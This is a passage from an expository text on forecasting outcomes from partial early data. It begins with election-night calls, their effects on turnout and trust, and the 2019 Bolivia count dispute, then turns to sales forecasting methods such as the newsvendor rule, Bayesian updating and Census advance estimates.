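On the same assumptions, Gore would have lost 28 votes, so Bush's net loss would have been 28. If the last share were instead a quarter, as the Michigan interviews suggested, Bush would have lost 140 votes gross and 70 net.

The third row rules out Lott's figure of 10,000. Even if every remaining Bush supporter had heard the call and gone home, the loss would have been 2,800. If people had also been voting at twice the normal rate at the end of the day, it would have been 5,600, still far below Lott's figure. *Toward a Pluralistic Vision of Methodology* (Brady, Collier and Seawright, 2006) describes the argument as a sequence of conditions that all had to hold for the loss to be plausible, and says that they did not all hold.

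The networks had also wrongly said that the polls in the Panhandle were closed, which could have deterred voters throughout the last hour and so affected more people than the call alone. About 25,000 people would normally vote in an hour, perhaps 16,800 of them for Bush, so a loss of 10,000 Bush votes would mean that six in ten of his voters gave up. *The impact of early media election calls on Republican voting rates* (Lott, 2005) argued against this explanation. In data going back to 1976, the drop in voting rates in 2000 was unusually large among Republicans, with little change among everyone else. A false report of closed polls should have deterred both groups.

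The longer series is evidence that something unusual happened to Republican turnout in the Panhandle, but not that a call in the last few minutes caused it. Beck suggests that Gore's supporters had raised turnout in Democratic areas, which made the Panhandle look low by comparison. A regression with only counties and years cannot separate that explanation from an effect of the call. Beck was sceptical of the research method Brady was promoting, but thought Brady had clearly won the argument about Florida. *Teaching Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets the dispute as an exercise for students.

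### French territories that voted after the result

The Panhandle voters had only minutes left to vote, but in French presidential elections before 2005, voters in some overseas territories still had hours left when the result was projected. French television announces an estimate of the result at 8 p.m. in Paris, when it is about 2 p.m. in the Caribbean and 9 a.m. in French Polynesia. Because the mainland has about 96% of the population and the territories to its west have only about 1.5% of the electorate, most people in those territories could learn who had won before they voted. Since 2005 they have voted on Saturday, a day before the mainland.

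Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, used the change as a natural experiment. They compared five western territories with four to the east of the mainland, where people had always voted before the result was known. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in turnout in the eastern territories from the change in the western ones, to remove anything that affected turnout everywhere.

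| Territories | Turnout in 2002 | Turnout in 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 46% | 65% | +19 |
| Eastern | 55% | 64% | +9 |

The difference is 10 points with these rounded figures, and Morton and colleagues put it at 11. If western turnout in 2002 would otherwise have been 57%, about one in five people who would have voted stayed at home because the result was known. Other versions of the calculation, which included more elections, used the mainland as a comparison or gave larger territories more weight, produced estimates between 6 and 18 points.

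The forecasts that had this effect were very accurate. In the six run-offs from 1981 to 2012, the 8 p.m. estimate of the winner's share was never off by more than 0.64 points. Even correct calls can therefore reduce turnout if a desk makes them while people are still voting.

As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison on parliamentary elections, where the mainland result does not decide who wins the local seat. They found no significant effect, but the check is weak. The estimate was 4 points with a standard error of 5, so its 95% interval, about −6 to +14, includes the 11 points found for presidential elections. With only nine territories, a local change unrelated to the reform could also account for part of the result.

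Morton and colleagues also found that, before the reform, western voters leaned more towards whoever had won on the mainland. This is a bandwagon effect, in which people join the winning side or its supporters become more likely to vote. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on turnout, because only two presidential elections, with two rounds each, took place after the reform. The change could reflect how popular those candidates were overseas.

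The 11 points are also close to a worst case, because the voters knew the result with near certainty, many knew it before they could have voted, and a French presidential ballot has no other contest on it. Americans who hear an early call for president may still want to vote in the other races on their ballot, such as those for senator or sheriff.

A later French case is closer to an ordinary leak. During the second round in 2017, Belgian and Swiss media, which French law does not bind, published exit polls while French polling stations were still open. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* compares turnout at different times of day with the first round and earlier elections, and finds that turnout fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points after publication.

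| Case | Time left to vote | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States 1980, district votes | up to about three hours on the West Coast | 1.1 points lower turnout (about 1.5 corrected) |
| United States 1980, interviews | the same | potentially 6% to 12% lower turnout |
| Florida Panhandle 2000, Lott | about ten minutes | at least 10,000 Bush votes |
| Florida Panhandle 2000, Brady | about ten minutes | fewer than 100 Bush votes |
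| French territories before 2005 | most or part of the day | 11 points lower turnout |
| France 2017 | the end of the day | 3 to 4 points lower turnout |

Apart from Lott's estimate and the Michigan interviews, these results fit the formula reasonably well. The loss is large when most of the electorate hasn't voted yet and nearly everyone knows the result, and tiny when only a few minutes are left to vote.

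In a survey of 66 countries cited by Morton and colleagues, 59 allowed exit polls on election day, but 41 of those banned publishing the results until voting had ended. Under their own rule, American desks wait until a state's last polls close before calling it. This protects voters in that state but not those further west, and the winner of a presidential race is often announced before people in Alaska and Hawaii have finished voting.

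### Harm to candidates and to the caller

A call made after the polls close can still affect what candidates do, though it can no longer affect turnout. When the networks called the election for Bush in the early hours of 8 November 2000, Gore phoned him to concede, then phoned again to withdraw the concession. Democrats complained that the networks' calls had prompted the concession and influenced how the public saw the recount, according to the Los Angeles Times' *News Networks Call Election Results With Caution*.

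This testimony comes from one side, and the effect it describes would be hard to measure because nobody can rerun the 36 days of the recount without the call. Opinion polls could show how many people regarded Bush as the winner, but he also led in the count throughout, which would have given him an advantage even without the networks' call.

A concession has no legal force in the United States, which limits the harm of conceding after a wrong call. Dan McCready, for example, withdrew his 2018 concession in North Carolina's 9th district a month later. Apparent losers can do themselves more damage by sending their lawyers and observers home while officials are still checking ballots. Apparent winners may have celebrated, accepted congratulations and begun hiring before the call is withdrawn.

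Wrong calls can harm the organizations that make them. After the inquiries into the 2000 calls, the networks and the AP closed the Voter News Service in January 2003. The 2000 calls were not the only reason, since the service's exit-poll system had also failed on the night of the 2002 midterms.

Lost audience is harder to measure. The clearest testimony is about Fox News, which correctly called Arizona in 2020. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Fox's chief executive, Suzanne Scott, had told colleagues in a recorded meeting after the election that ratings would have been higher in the following days without that call. Her remark suggests that Fox lost viewers partly because they disliked the call and partly because it removed the suspense.

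If suspense keeps people watching, a broadcaster can gain viewers by waiting. Its cost of delay in the formula would then be negative, so it would benefit from waiting no matter how certain the result was. A data company whose customers pay for speed has the opposite incentive. An executive's view of the ratings does not measure either effect, because so much else was happening that week. A better test would compare a desk's audience before and after a retraction with the audiences of rivals that had waited.

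### Whether slow results lower trust

There is better evidence on the harm from waiting, because experiments have randomly given people different information. In *Can prebunking messages convince voters to trust delayed results?*, Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues (2024) told Americans that Arizona's results had taken several days to report, and people who learned this trusted the election less. The published article, *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, describes the decrease as large. The experiment had nearly 10,000 participants, and the researchers registered their plan in advance, which prevented them from choosing the most striking comparison afterwards.

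Before hearing about the delay, others watched a short video about why counting can take time. Psychologists call this prebunking, because the explanation comes before the claim or event that might mislead people. The video more than made up for the loss of trust.

That does not necessarily mean the delay had stopped doing harm. Suppose trust averages 70 on a scale of 100, falls to 60 among people who hear about a delay, and is 72 among people who see the video before hearing about it. If the video alone would have raised trust to 82, it adds twelve points with or without the delay, and the delay still lowers trust by ten. If the video alone would have left trust at 72, the delay no longer lowers trust among people who have seen it. The video is worth showing in either case.

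The participants were also reading about a long count in a survey, not living through one while candidates accused each other of cheating. Scientific American reported a similar reservation about experiments in the United States and Brazil that gave people facts about election security. Outside experts praised the research but doubted that one message could do much for voters who hear false claims every day. In the American experiment, the facts raised confidence only when the researchers left out a warning that others might try to mislead the participants. Plain information about how the count works may be more useful than a warning about misinformation.

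There is some evidence that the benefit lasts. Caltech's *Using AI to thwart election misinformation* describes an AI tool that drafts articles prebunking election rumours. The articles reduced the damage that rumours did to people's confidence, among supporters of both parties, and the effect was still measurable a week later, which is longer than many disputed counts take. However, the test concerned rumours, not slow results.

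These studies measure the effect of a slow count, and a decision desk cannot speed up the count by making a correct call on election night. The call might reassure people while counting continues, or it might make the remaining days look suspicious to the losing side. Lockhart and colleagues varied what people heard about the length of the count, not when somebody named a winner, so their comparison does not settle which.

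Waiting to call a result can also let others announce their own. When Mexico's electoral authority declined to name a winner on election night in 2006, both leading candidates claimed victory.

### Bolivia in 2019

In Bolivia's presidential election of 20 October 2019, a pause in reporting contributed to a serious crisis. A candidate could win in the first round with more than half the vote, or with at least 40% and a ten-point lead. Officials published a fast preliminary count alongside the slower official one. On election night they stopped updating the preliminary count with about 84% of the tally sheets in. President Evo Morales was then just under eight points ahead of Carlos Mesa, which pointed to a run-off.

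When updates resumed about a day later, with 95% of the sheets in, the lead had passed ten points. The official result was 47.1% to 36.5%, and the lead of about 10.6 points was enough to avoid a second round.

Morales needed to lead by about 21 points in the last 16% of the sheets to finish ten points ahead overall, assuming those sheets held as many votes each as the earlier ones. The official result implies that he led by about 25 points in them. Whether a lead that large was suspicious depends on where those sheets came from.

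The Organization of American States (OAS), which had sent observers, said the next day that the change in the trend was drastic and hard to explain. Its auditors later argued that Morales's share had jumped in the last 5% of the count and that he would not have had a ten-point lead without the jump. They also reported other kinds of evidence, including computer servers that officials had not disclosed and tally sheets with signs of forgery.

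The OAS released its preliminary findings on 10 November. Morales promised a new election that morning and resigned hours later, after the head of the armed forces urged him to go. More than 30 people died in the unrest after the election.

Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez re-examined the statistical case in *Do Shifts in Late-Counted Votes Signal Fraud?* (2022) and could explain the shift towards Morales without assuming fraud. Most of it came from the polling places' region and how rural they were, because places that favoured Morales tended to report later. The apparent jump at the end came from errors in the OAS's method and in its handling of the data.

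A Washington think tank critical of the OAS had commissioned an earlier analysis from Jack Williams and John Curiel. They used the votes reported before the pause to project a final lead of about 10.5 points, almost exactly the official result. The match shows that the late votes were in line with the early ones, but this method, which American decision desks also use for late-reporting cities, would not reveal tampering that affected both.

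The reply by Idrobo and colleagues removes the statistical argument for fraud in the late votes. It does not address the servers or the forged sheets, and the three researchers did not claim to show that the election was clean. The strongest point against the OAS is that it raised the alarm about the trend within a day, before anyone had checked whether geography could explain it. In the OAS's defence, officials had stopped publishing just when the result was in doubt and had given no convincing reason.

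The pause was only one cause of what followed. Morales was seeking a fourth term although voters had rejected a change to the term limit in a 2016 referendum, and many of his opponents already expected fraud. The pause also differed from an ordinary wait, in which the public can watch results arrive slowly. Continuous updates and a projection that allowed for the rural vote would have let the public judge the late shift as it happened.

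### Weighing one against the other

The case for waiting until the polls close is fairly clear. Waiting delays the call by a few hours at most, and the turnout studies give good reason to think that calling earlier reduces turnout, though their estimates of how much differ widely.

Once voting has ended, there is no common unit for comparing the harm of a wrong call with the harm of waiting. The trust experiments measure the effect of a delay, but they don't include a group who saw a desk name a winner and then retract the call. So we don't know whether a retraction damages trust ten times as much as another day's wait, which would justify calling at 90% confidence, or 200 times as much, which would justify NBC's 99.5%. The answer probably differs between a quiet race for Congress and a presidential election in which one side already expects to be cheated.

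A good explanation of the count reduces the harm done by waiting, which raises the confidence a desk needs before it calls a race. If that threshold is 99% and an explanation halves the harm, the threshold rises to 99.5%. An election office can provide the explanation weeks beforehand, regardless of which desks later decide to wait.

The desk also bears only part of either cost. In the earlier example of a news site, a wrong call cost $50,000 and waiting cost $1,000, so the site should call a race when it is more than 98% sure. If a wrong call also did $150,000 of harm to candidates and voters, the right threshold for society would be 99.5%. If a wrong call did no such harm, but the delay did an extra $9,000 of harm to the public by giving false claims of victory time to spread, the threshold would be 80%. A desk that considers only the subscriptions it might lose can therefore call too soon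 or wait too long.

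## Using early sales to predict and supply a season

A sales forecast holds only under a particular plan for prices and stock, because customers can still respond to a price cut or an empty shelf. The cost of an error also grows with its size, so a company that makes 1,000 coats too many loses roughly ten times as much as one that makes 100 too many.

### Dividing by the usual share of the season

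As in the earlier example of a toy, the simplest forecast divides sales so far, S, by k, the share of a season's sales that customers have usually bought by that date:

forecast total = S/k.

A company can find k by dividing its sales up to the same date in earlier seasons by those seasons' totals. Suppose a clothing company has sold 6,000 coats by the end of September, when it has usually sold 20% of the season's total. The forecast is 30,000 coats. If the share this year is actually 18%, the total will be 33,333, and if it is 22%, 27,273.

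The same error in k matters less later in the season. The table shows the effect of customers buying slightly earlier than usual, so that the share of the season's sales already made is one percentage point higher than the company assumes.

| Assumed share of the season's sales | Forecast is too high by |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 1.25% |

The spread of k in past seasons gives a rough range for the forecast. If the company had sold 17%, 20% and 23% of its coats by the end of September in the last three years, 6,000 sales by that date this year could mean a season total anywhere from about 26,100 to 35,300. Early sales alone do not show whether demand is strong or just early, because a cold September may only bring forward purchases that customers would otherwise have made in October.

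### Combining an advance forecast with early orders

Scaling leaves out what the company believed before the season. A Bayesian update combines that belief with the early sales and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. Aviv and Federgruen, in *Design for Postponement*, trace the idea in stock planning back to 1952 and use a model in which weekly demand is an unknown average plus random variation. In their account, clothing distributors get the prior for a new item's average sales from a team of buyers, and estimate how much sales vary from week to week from past sales of similar garments.

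Let the prior for average weekly demand have mean m₀ and standard deviation τ, and let weekly sales vary around the true average with standard deviation σ. If average sales over the first n weeks are x̄, the new estimate is

m₁ = m₀ + w(x̄ − m₀), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

Suppose the buyers expect to sell 1,000 coats a week over a 20-week season, with τ = 300 and σ = 400. Sales in the first four weeks average 1,400 a week. The weight w is 90,000/(90,000 + 40,000), or 69%, so the estimate rises to 1,277 a week. Adding 16 weeks at that rate to the 5,600 coats already sold gives a forecast of about 26,000. The buyers' original forecast was 20,000, and simple scaling would give 28,000. After one week, w would have been 36%.

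The standard deviation of the season's total also falls, from about 6,260 before the season to 3,110 after four weeks. Most of the 3,110 comes from uncertainty about the average, because an error there affects all 16 remaining weeks in the same direction. A company that treated 1,277 as the true average would calculate a standard deviation of only 1,600. Aviv and Federgruen cite 1984 research showing that ignoring this uncertainty can cause major errors in both order sizes and expected costs.

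### How much to stock

How much to order depends on the cost of each kind of mistake as well as the probability distribution of demand, even if that distribution is known perfectly. Let Cu be the cost of being one unit short, usually the lost profit, and Co the cost of having one unit left over. Let F(Q) be the probability that demand is no more than Q.

If the company already has Q units, one more will sell with probability 1 − F(Q), which avoids a loss of Cu. Otherwise it will be left over and cost Co. Adding it is worthwhile as long as

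(1 − F(Q))Cu > F(Q)Co.

The best quantity is where the two sides are equal:

F(Q) = Cu/(Cu + Co).

This is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Like the cost rule for calls, it uses a ratio of costs to set a required probability.

Bicer, Hagspiel and de Treville give figures for an American football jersey that cost Reebok $9.50 to make. It sold for $21.60, and an unsold one brought in $8.46. The profit lost on each missed sale (Cu) is therefore $12.10, and the loss on each unsold jersey (Co) is $1.04, so the required probability of meeting all demand is 92%. If expected demand is 1,000 with a standard deviation of 500, a bell curve gives an order of about 1,705 jerseys. A log-normal curve, which allows for a few very high sales figures and rules out negative ones, gives about 1,740.

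Reebok should then expect to have jerseys left over about 92% of the time, so leftover stock is not in itself evidence of a poor forecast. If an unsold jersey brought in only $2, the required probability would drop to 62% and the bell-curve order to about 1,150, even with the same demand forecast.

### What a later order is worth

Waiting for early sales makes the forecast more precise, but late production often costs more. With bell-curve demand and the best order, the expected cost of shortages and leftovers is

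(Cu + Co) × σ × φ(z),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the forecast for the whole season. The order is z standard deviations above expected demand, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The cost is proportional to σ, so halving the uncertainty halves the cost.

Suppose a company loses $30 for each coat it is short (Cu) and $10 for each coat left unsold (Co). Under the newsvendor model, it should stock enough coats to have a 75% chance of meeting demand. The company expects to sell 10,000, and using early sales would reduce the standard deviation of its forecast from 3,000 to 1,200.

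| | Order before the season | Order after early sales |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of demand | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Best order if expected demand is still 10,000 | 12,023 | 10,809 |
| Expected cost of shortages and leftovers | $38,100 | $15,300 |

Waiting saves about $22,900, or $2.29 for each coat the company expects to sell. The company should pay at most about $2.14 extra per coat for later production, slightly less than the saving, because a higher production cost also reduces the profit on each sale and increases the loss on each unsold coat. This assumes the later order still arrives in time to meet all demand.

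The company can also split the order between early and late production. Suppose late production costs $2 more per coat. Making a coat early saves $2 if it is needed and loses $10 if it is not, so early production makes sense for coats with less than a one-in-six chance of being surplus, which is about the first 7,100. That figure would be right if the company could predict demand exactly from early sales. Because it can't, it should make somewhat more than 7,100 coats early.

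The cost of a later order may also be uncertain. *Optimal Ordering Decisions with Uncertain Cost and Demand Forecast Updating* analyses a retailer who can order at either of two times before the season, where the price at the second time could be higher or lower than at the first. The retailer has to weigh the better forecast gained by waiting against the risk of a higher price.

Companies can also stay flexible through spare capacity and their choice of supplier, according to Fisher, Hammond and colleagues (1997) in *Configuring a Supply Chain to Reduce the Cost of Demand Uncertainty*. Aviv and Federgruen study postponement, in which a factory makes a common product first and turns it into different versions later. A knitwear company might make undyed sweaters and dye them once it knows which colours are selling. In Aviv and Federgruen's model, learning from early sales always increases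 the benefit of this delay.

*The Benefits of Advance Booking Discount Programs* proposes that a retailer create early sales by offering a discount to customers who order before the season, then use these orders to update its forecast. But bargain hunters may prefer different products from customers who pay full price, so early orders can mislead a retailer just as postal votes can mislead a decision desk.

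### Skiwear at Sport Obermeyer

Fashion companies often have to commit to most of their production before they have any orders. Fisher and Raman (1996), in *Reducing the Cost of Demand Uncertainty Through Accurate Response to Early Sales*, applied a two-stage plan at a skiwear company, Sport Obermeyer. Li's presentation of the study, given under the same title for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, includes the timetable. The company made its forecast in October and committed to 40% of production in November. Shops placed their orders between mid-February and May, and the full-price selling season began in September.

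The plan has three steps:

1. Before any orders arrive, choose a first production quantity for each product.
2. Observe the early orders and update the forecast of each product's total demand.
3. Choose the final quantities. No product's total can be lower than its first quantity, and the factories' capacity limits how much they can add across all products.

The aim is to minimise the expected cost of making too much or too little. Each missing unit costs the wholesale price minus the variable cost of production, and each surplus unit costs the variable cost minus its salvage value. Li reports that a missing unit generally cost three to four times as much as a surplus one, so the newsvendor probability was between 75% and 80%.

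Because the styles were new, Fisher and Raman based the first forecasts on judgement. Each member of a committee separately estimated sales of each product. The members' disagreement was a useful measure of uncertainty, because the standard deviations predicted from it correlated well with the actual errors. Fisher and Raman then assumed that early and total demand followed a joint bell curve. They took the correlation between the two, ρ, from the previous season, using one value for each of five product categories.

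They also needed the mean and standard deviation of early demand. The mean is k times expected total demand, where k is again the share of the season that falls in the early period. If δ is the correlation between early demand and the rest of the season's demand, and σ is the standard deviation of the total, the standard deviation of early demand is

σ₀ = σ[ρ − δ√((1 − ρ²)/(1 − δ²))].

Once the early orders are in, the standard deviation of total demand falls from σ to σ√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between early orders and total demand. A correlation of 0.5 still leaves 87% of the original uncertainty, but 0.9 leaves 44% and 0.95 leaves 31%. According to Aviv and Federgruen, Fisher and Raman documented a dramatic improvement in forecasts after only 20% of sales.

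Such an improvement is possible only if products that sell well early usually keep selling well. If early demand didn't help predict later demand, seeing the first 20% would remove only the uncertainty about that 20%. The correlation with the total would then be about √0.2, or 0.45, and 89% of the original uncertainty would remain.

In the first stage, the company mainly decides which products to make early. Suppose all products have the same costs and the same ρ. The extra risk from making one more unit of a product early then depends only on how many standard deviations its first quantity is below its expected demand, so the best plan keeps that number the same for every product. Consider two parkas, each with expected demand of 1,000, but with standard deviations of 200 and 600. If the company has to commit to 800 parkas, or 40% of total expected demand, each first quantity should be 1.5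 standard deviations below the mean, which is 700 of the more predictable parka and 100 of the other. The company should wait for orders before making more.

Fisher and Raman found that their method cut costs enough to raise profits by 60% compared with the company's existing informal response to early orders, and would roughly quadruple profits compared with no response at all. If profit with no response is 1, it is about 2.5 with the informal response and 4 with the new method. The company was therefore already getting about half of the possible gain by using its own judgement.

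A modest saving can raise profit by a large percentage. If profit were 5% of revenue, for example, saving 3% of revenue would raise profit by 60%.

The study is good evidence that responding to early orders was valuable at this company, but a skiwear business has unusually uncertain demand and a short season. The result without a response was also estimated rather than observed. Li points out that the application did not use the approximate method developed in the paper, so the gains do not test that method. Li also notes that a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom might fit the demand data better than a bell curve. If so, extreme surpluses and shortages would be more common than the model assumed, because the t distribution has much heavier tails.

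### When empty shelves hide demand

The forecasts so far treat sales as equal to demand. But a shop that sells all 100 coats it stocked knows only that at least 100 people wanted one. Statisticians call such data censored, because the stock limit hides any demand above it.

Suppose demand averages 100 coats a season with a standard deviation of 30, and the shop stocks 100. Average sales are then about 88, because the shop can't sell more than 100 coats in a good season to make up for a bad one. If the shop mistakes 88 for average demand and stocks that many the next season, expected sales fall to 81. Stocking 81 reduces them to about 76, so the forecast keeps falling although demand has not changed.

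Sales figures understate demand when a product sells out, and products with low margins should sell out more often. Under the newsvendor rule, the Reebok jersey should sell out in about 8% of seasons, while a product for which a unit short (Cu) costs as much as a unit left over (Co) should sell out in half of them.

When a shop sells out, a simple way to estimate demand for the whole season is to extend the rate of sales from before the stock ran out. If a shop sold its 60 coats in the first three weeks of a five-week season, it was selling 20 a week and might have sold 100 in all. This can overestimate demand, since some shops sell out early only because of a few unusually good days. A more careful Bayesian update treats 60 as a minimum and revises the prior using the probability that demand would be at least 60, rather than exactly 60.

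Substitution adds another error. If customers who wanted a red coat buy a blue one because red has sold out, the sales records understate demand for red and overstate it for blue. A company that reorders from those records will make too many blue coats.

### Growth curves with the ceiling too low

A product that is new to the market has no earlier seasons from which to calculate k. Forecasters often fit a growth curve to its early sales instead. In the Bass model, a standard choice for first purchases of new products, the number of new buyers in each period is

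(p + qN/m)(m − N),

where N is the number of people who have already bought the product and m is the ceiling, the number who eventually will. The coefficient p represents people who buy independently, and q represents imitation of earlier buyers.

Early data contain little information about m. The table shows sales per period under two invented sets of values.

| Buyers so far | Ceiling 1,000,000 (p = 0.01, q = 0.40) | Ceiling 500,000 (p = 0.02, q = 0.41) |
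|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 28,500 | 27,450 |
| 100,000 | 45,000 | 40,800 |
| 400,000 | 102,000 | 34,800 |

At 50,000 buyers, the two curves differ by less than 4%, even though one ceiling is twice the other. Ordinary variation in sales could easily hide that gap. By 400,000 buyers the difference is obvious, but the company has already had to decide how many factories to build.

*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) found that the errors are also biased downward. The estimated ceiling is often close to the latest count of buyers, and it rises as the count does. Across twelve innovations, the estimated ceiling rose about 5% when the number of buyers rose 10%. If a company has 400,000 buyers and estimates a ceiling of 500,000, it can expect the estimate to rise to about 525,000 by the time it has 440,000 buyers.

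Products change and populations grow, so a rising estimate might reflect a growing market. To test this, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated sales from a Bass model with a fixed ceiling and found about the same pattern. Under conditions like those in marketing, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low. The bias was larger when data were noisy, observations were few and sales were still far from the ceiling, as is usual early in a product's life.

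For six innovations, adding parameters to make the model more flexible made its estimates change even more as new data arrived. A forecaster does better to take the ceiling from outside evidence, such as the number of households that could use the product, and to use early sales to estimate how quickly the product will spread.

### The first official estimate of retail sales

Official statisticians also have to estimate totals from early reports. About two weeks after each month ends, the US Census Bureau publishes an advance estimate of retail and food-service sales. It surveys about 4,800 firms, a random subsample of its larger monthly survey, to represent more than three million (*Advance Monthly Sales for Retail and Food Services, July 2026*, 2026).

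For each detailed industry, the Bureau divides this month's weighted sales by last month's, using only firms that reported in both months. It multiplies that ratio by last month's estimate from the larger survey. If the reporting firms' sales rose from $500 million to $510 million, the ratio is 1.02, and an industry estimate of $40 billion last month becomes $40.8 billion this month. The method resembles projecting an election from swings, with last month's sales as the baseline.

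The Bureau revises the estimate as more firms report. Over the 12 months to July 2026, the median size of the revisions to the monthly change in total sales was 0.1 percentage points, and the revisions cancelled out on average. Revisions were larger for individual trades, with medians of 0.5 points for furniture shops and 0.9 for miscellaneous retailers.

| Month in 2026 | First estimate of monthly change | Estimate one month later |
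|---|---|---|
| June | +0.2% | +0.2% |
| July | −0.6% | −0.5% |
| August | +1.2% | +1.3% |
| September | +0.8% | +0.8% |

*Retail sales rise a better-than-expected 1.2% in August* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) gives the July revision and the first August figure. Economists had expected sales to rise 0.7% in August, 0.5 percentage points below the advance estimate and a miss five times the size of the typical revision. *U.S. retail sales growth slows as inflation weighs on consumers* (Xinhua, 2026) shows that September's figure was still 0.8% when the Bureau first estimated October's increase at 0.2%.

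The estimated level of sales changed much more. On 28 September 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau revised its monthly figures to include historical corrections and the results of its annual surveys for 2023 and 2024. The bureau's *Monthly Retail Trade* then put September's sales at $745.0 billion, after increases of 0.8% that month and 1.3% in August. Those figures imply about $730 billion for July, 4.5% below the advance estimate of $763.6 billion.

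That difference is about four times the 1.1% standard error the Bureau gave for the level of sales. The standard error covers only sampling error, not reporting mistakes or gaps in coverage. If the baseline is 4.5% too high, multiplying it by an accurate monthly ratio gives a total that is also 4.5% too high. The advance estimate can therefore be a good guide to monthly growth but a poor one to the size of the market. A retailer with sales of $7.64 billion in July would have calculated a market share of 1.00% from the first figure and 1.05% from the later one.

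Card purchases provide an earlier estimate of retail sales. The broadcaster CNBC and the National Retail Federation, a trade group, produce the Retail Monitor from purchases on more than 140 million cards and do not revise its results. In SGB Media's *U.S. Census Bureau Reports 5.0 Percent Growth in August Retail Sales*, annual growth in August 2025 was 6.8% by the Monitor's measure and 5.0% by the Bureau's. With so many cards, chance error is tiny, but card purchases are not a random sample of all spending, and the two measures may not cover the same shops.

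The monthly readings for October 2026 were closer. *Sales rise in October but at slowest pace in nearly a year* (Wilson, 2026) reported a 0.15% increase from the Monitor six days before the Bureau published its figure of 0.2%. But the Monitor's total leaves out car dealers and petrol stations, which the Bureau's includes. A fair test would compare the Monitor with the Bureau's revised figures for the same kinds of shops over many months.
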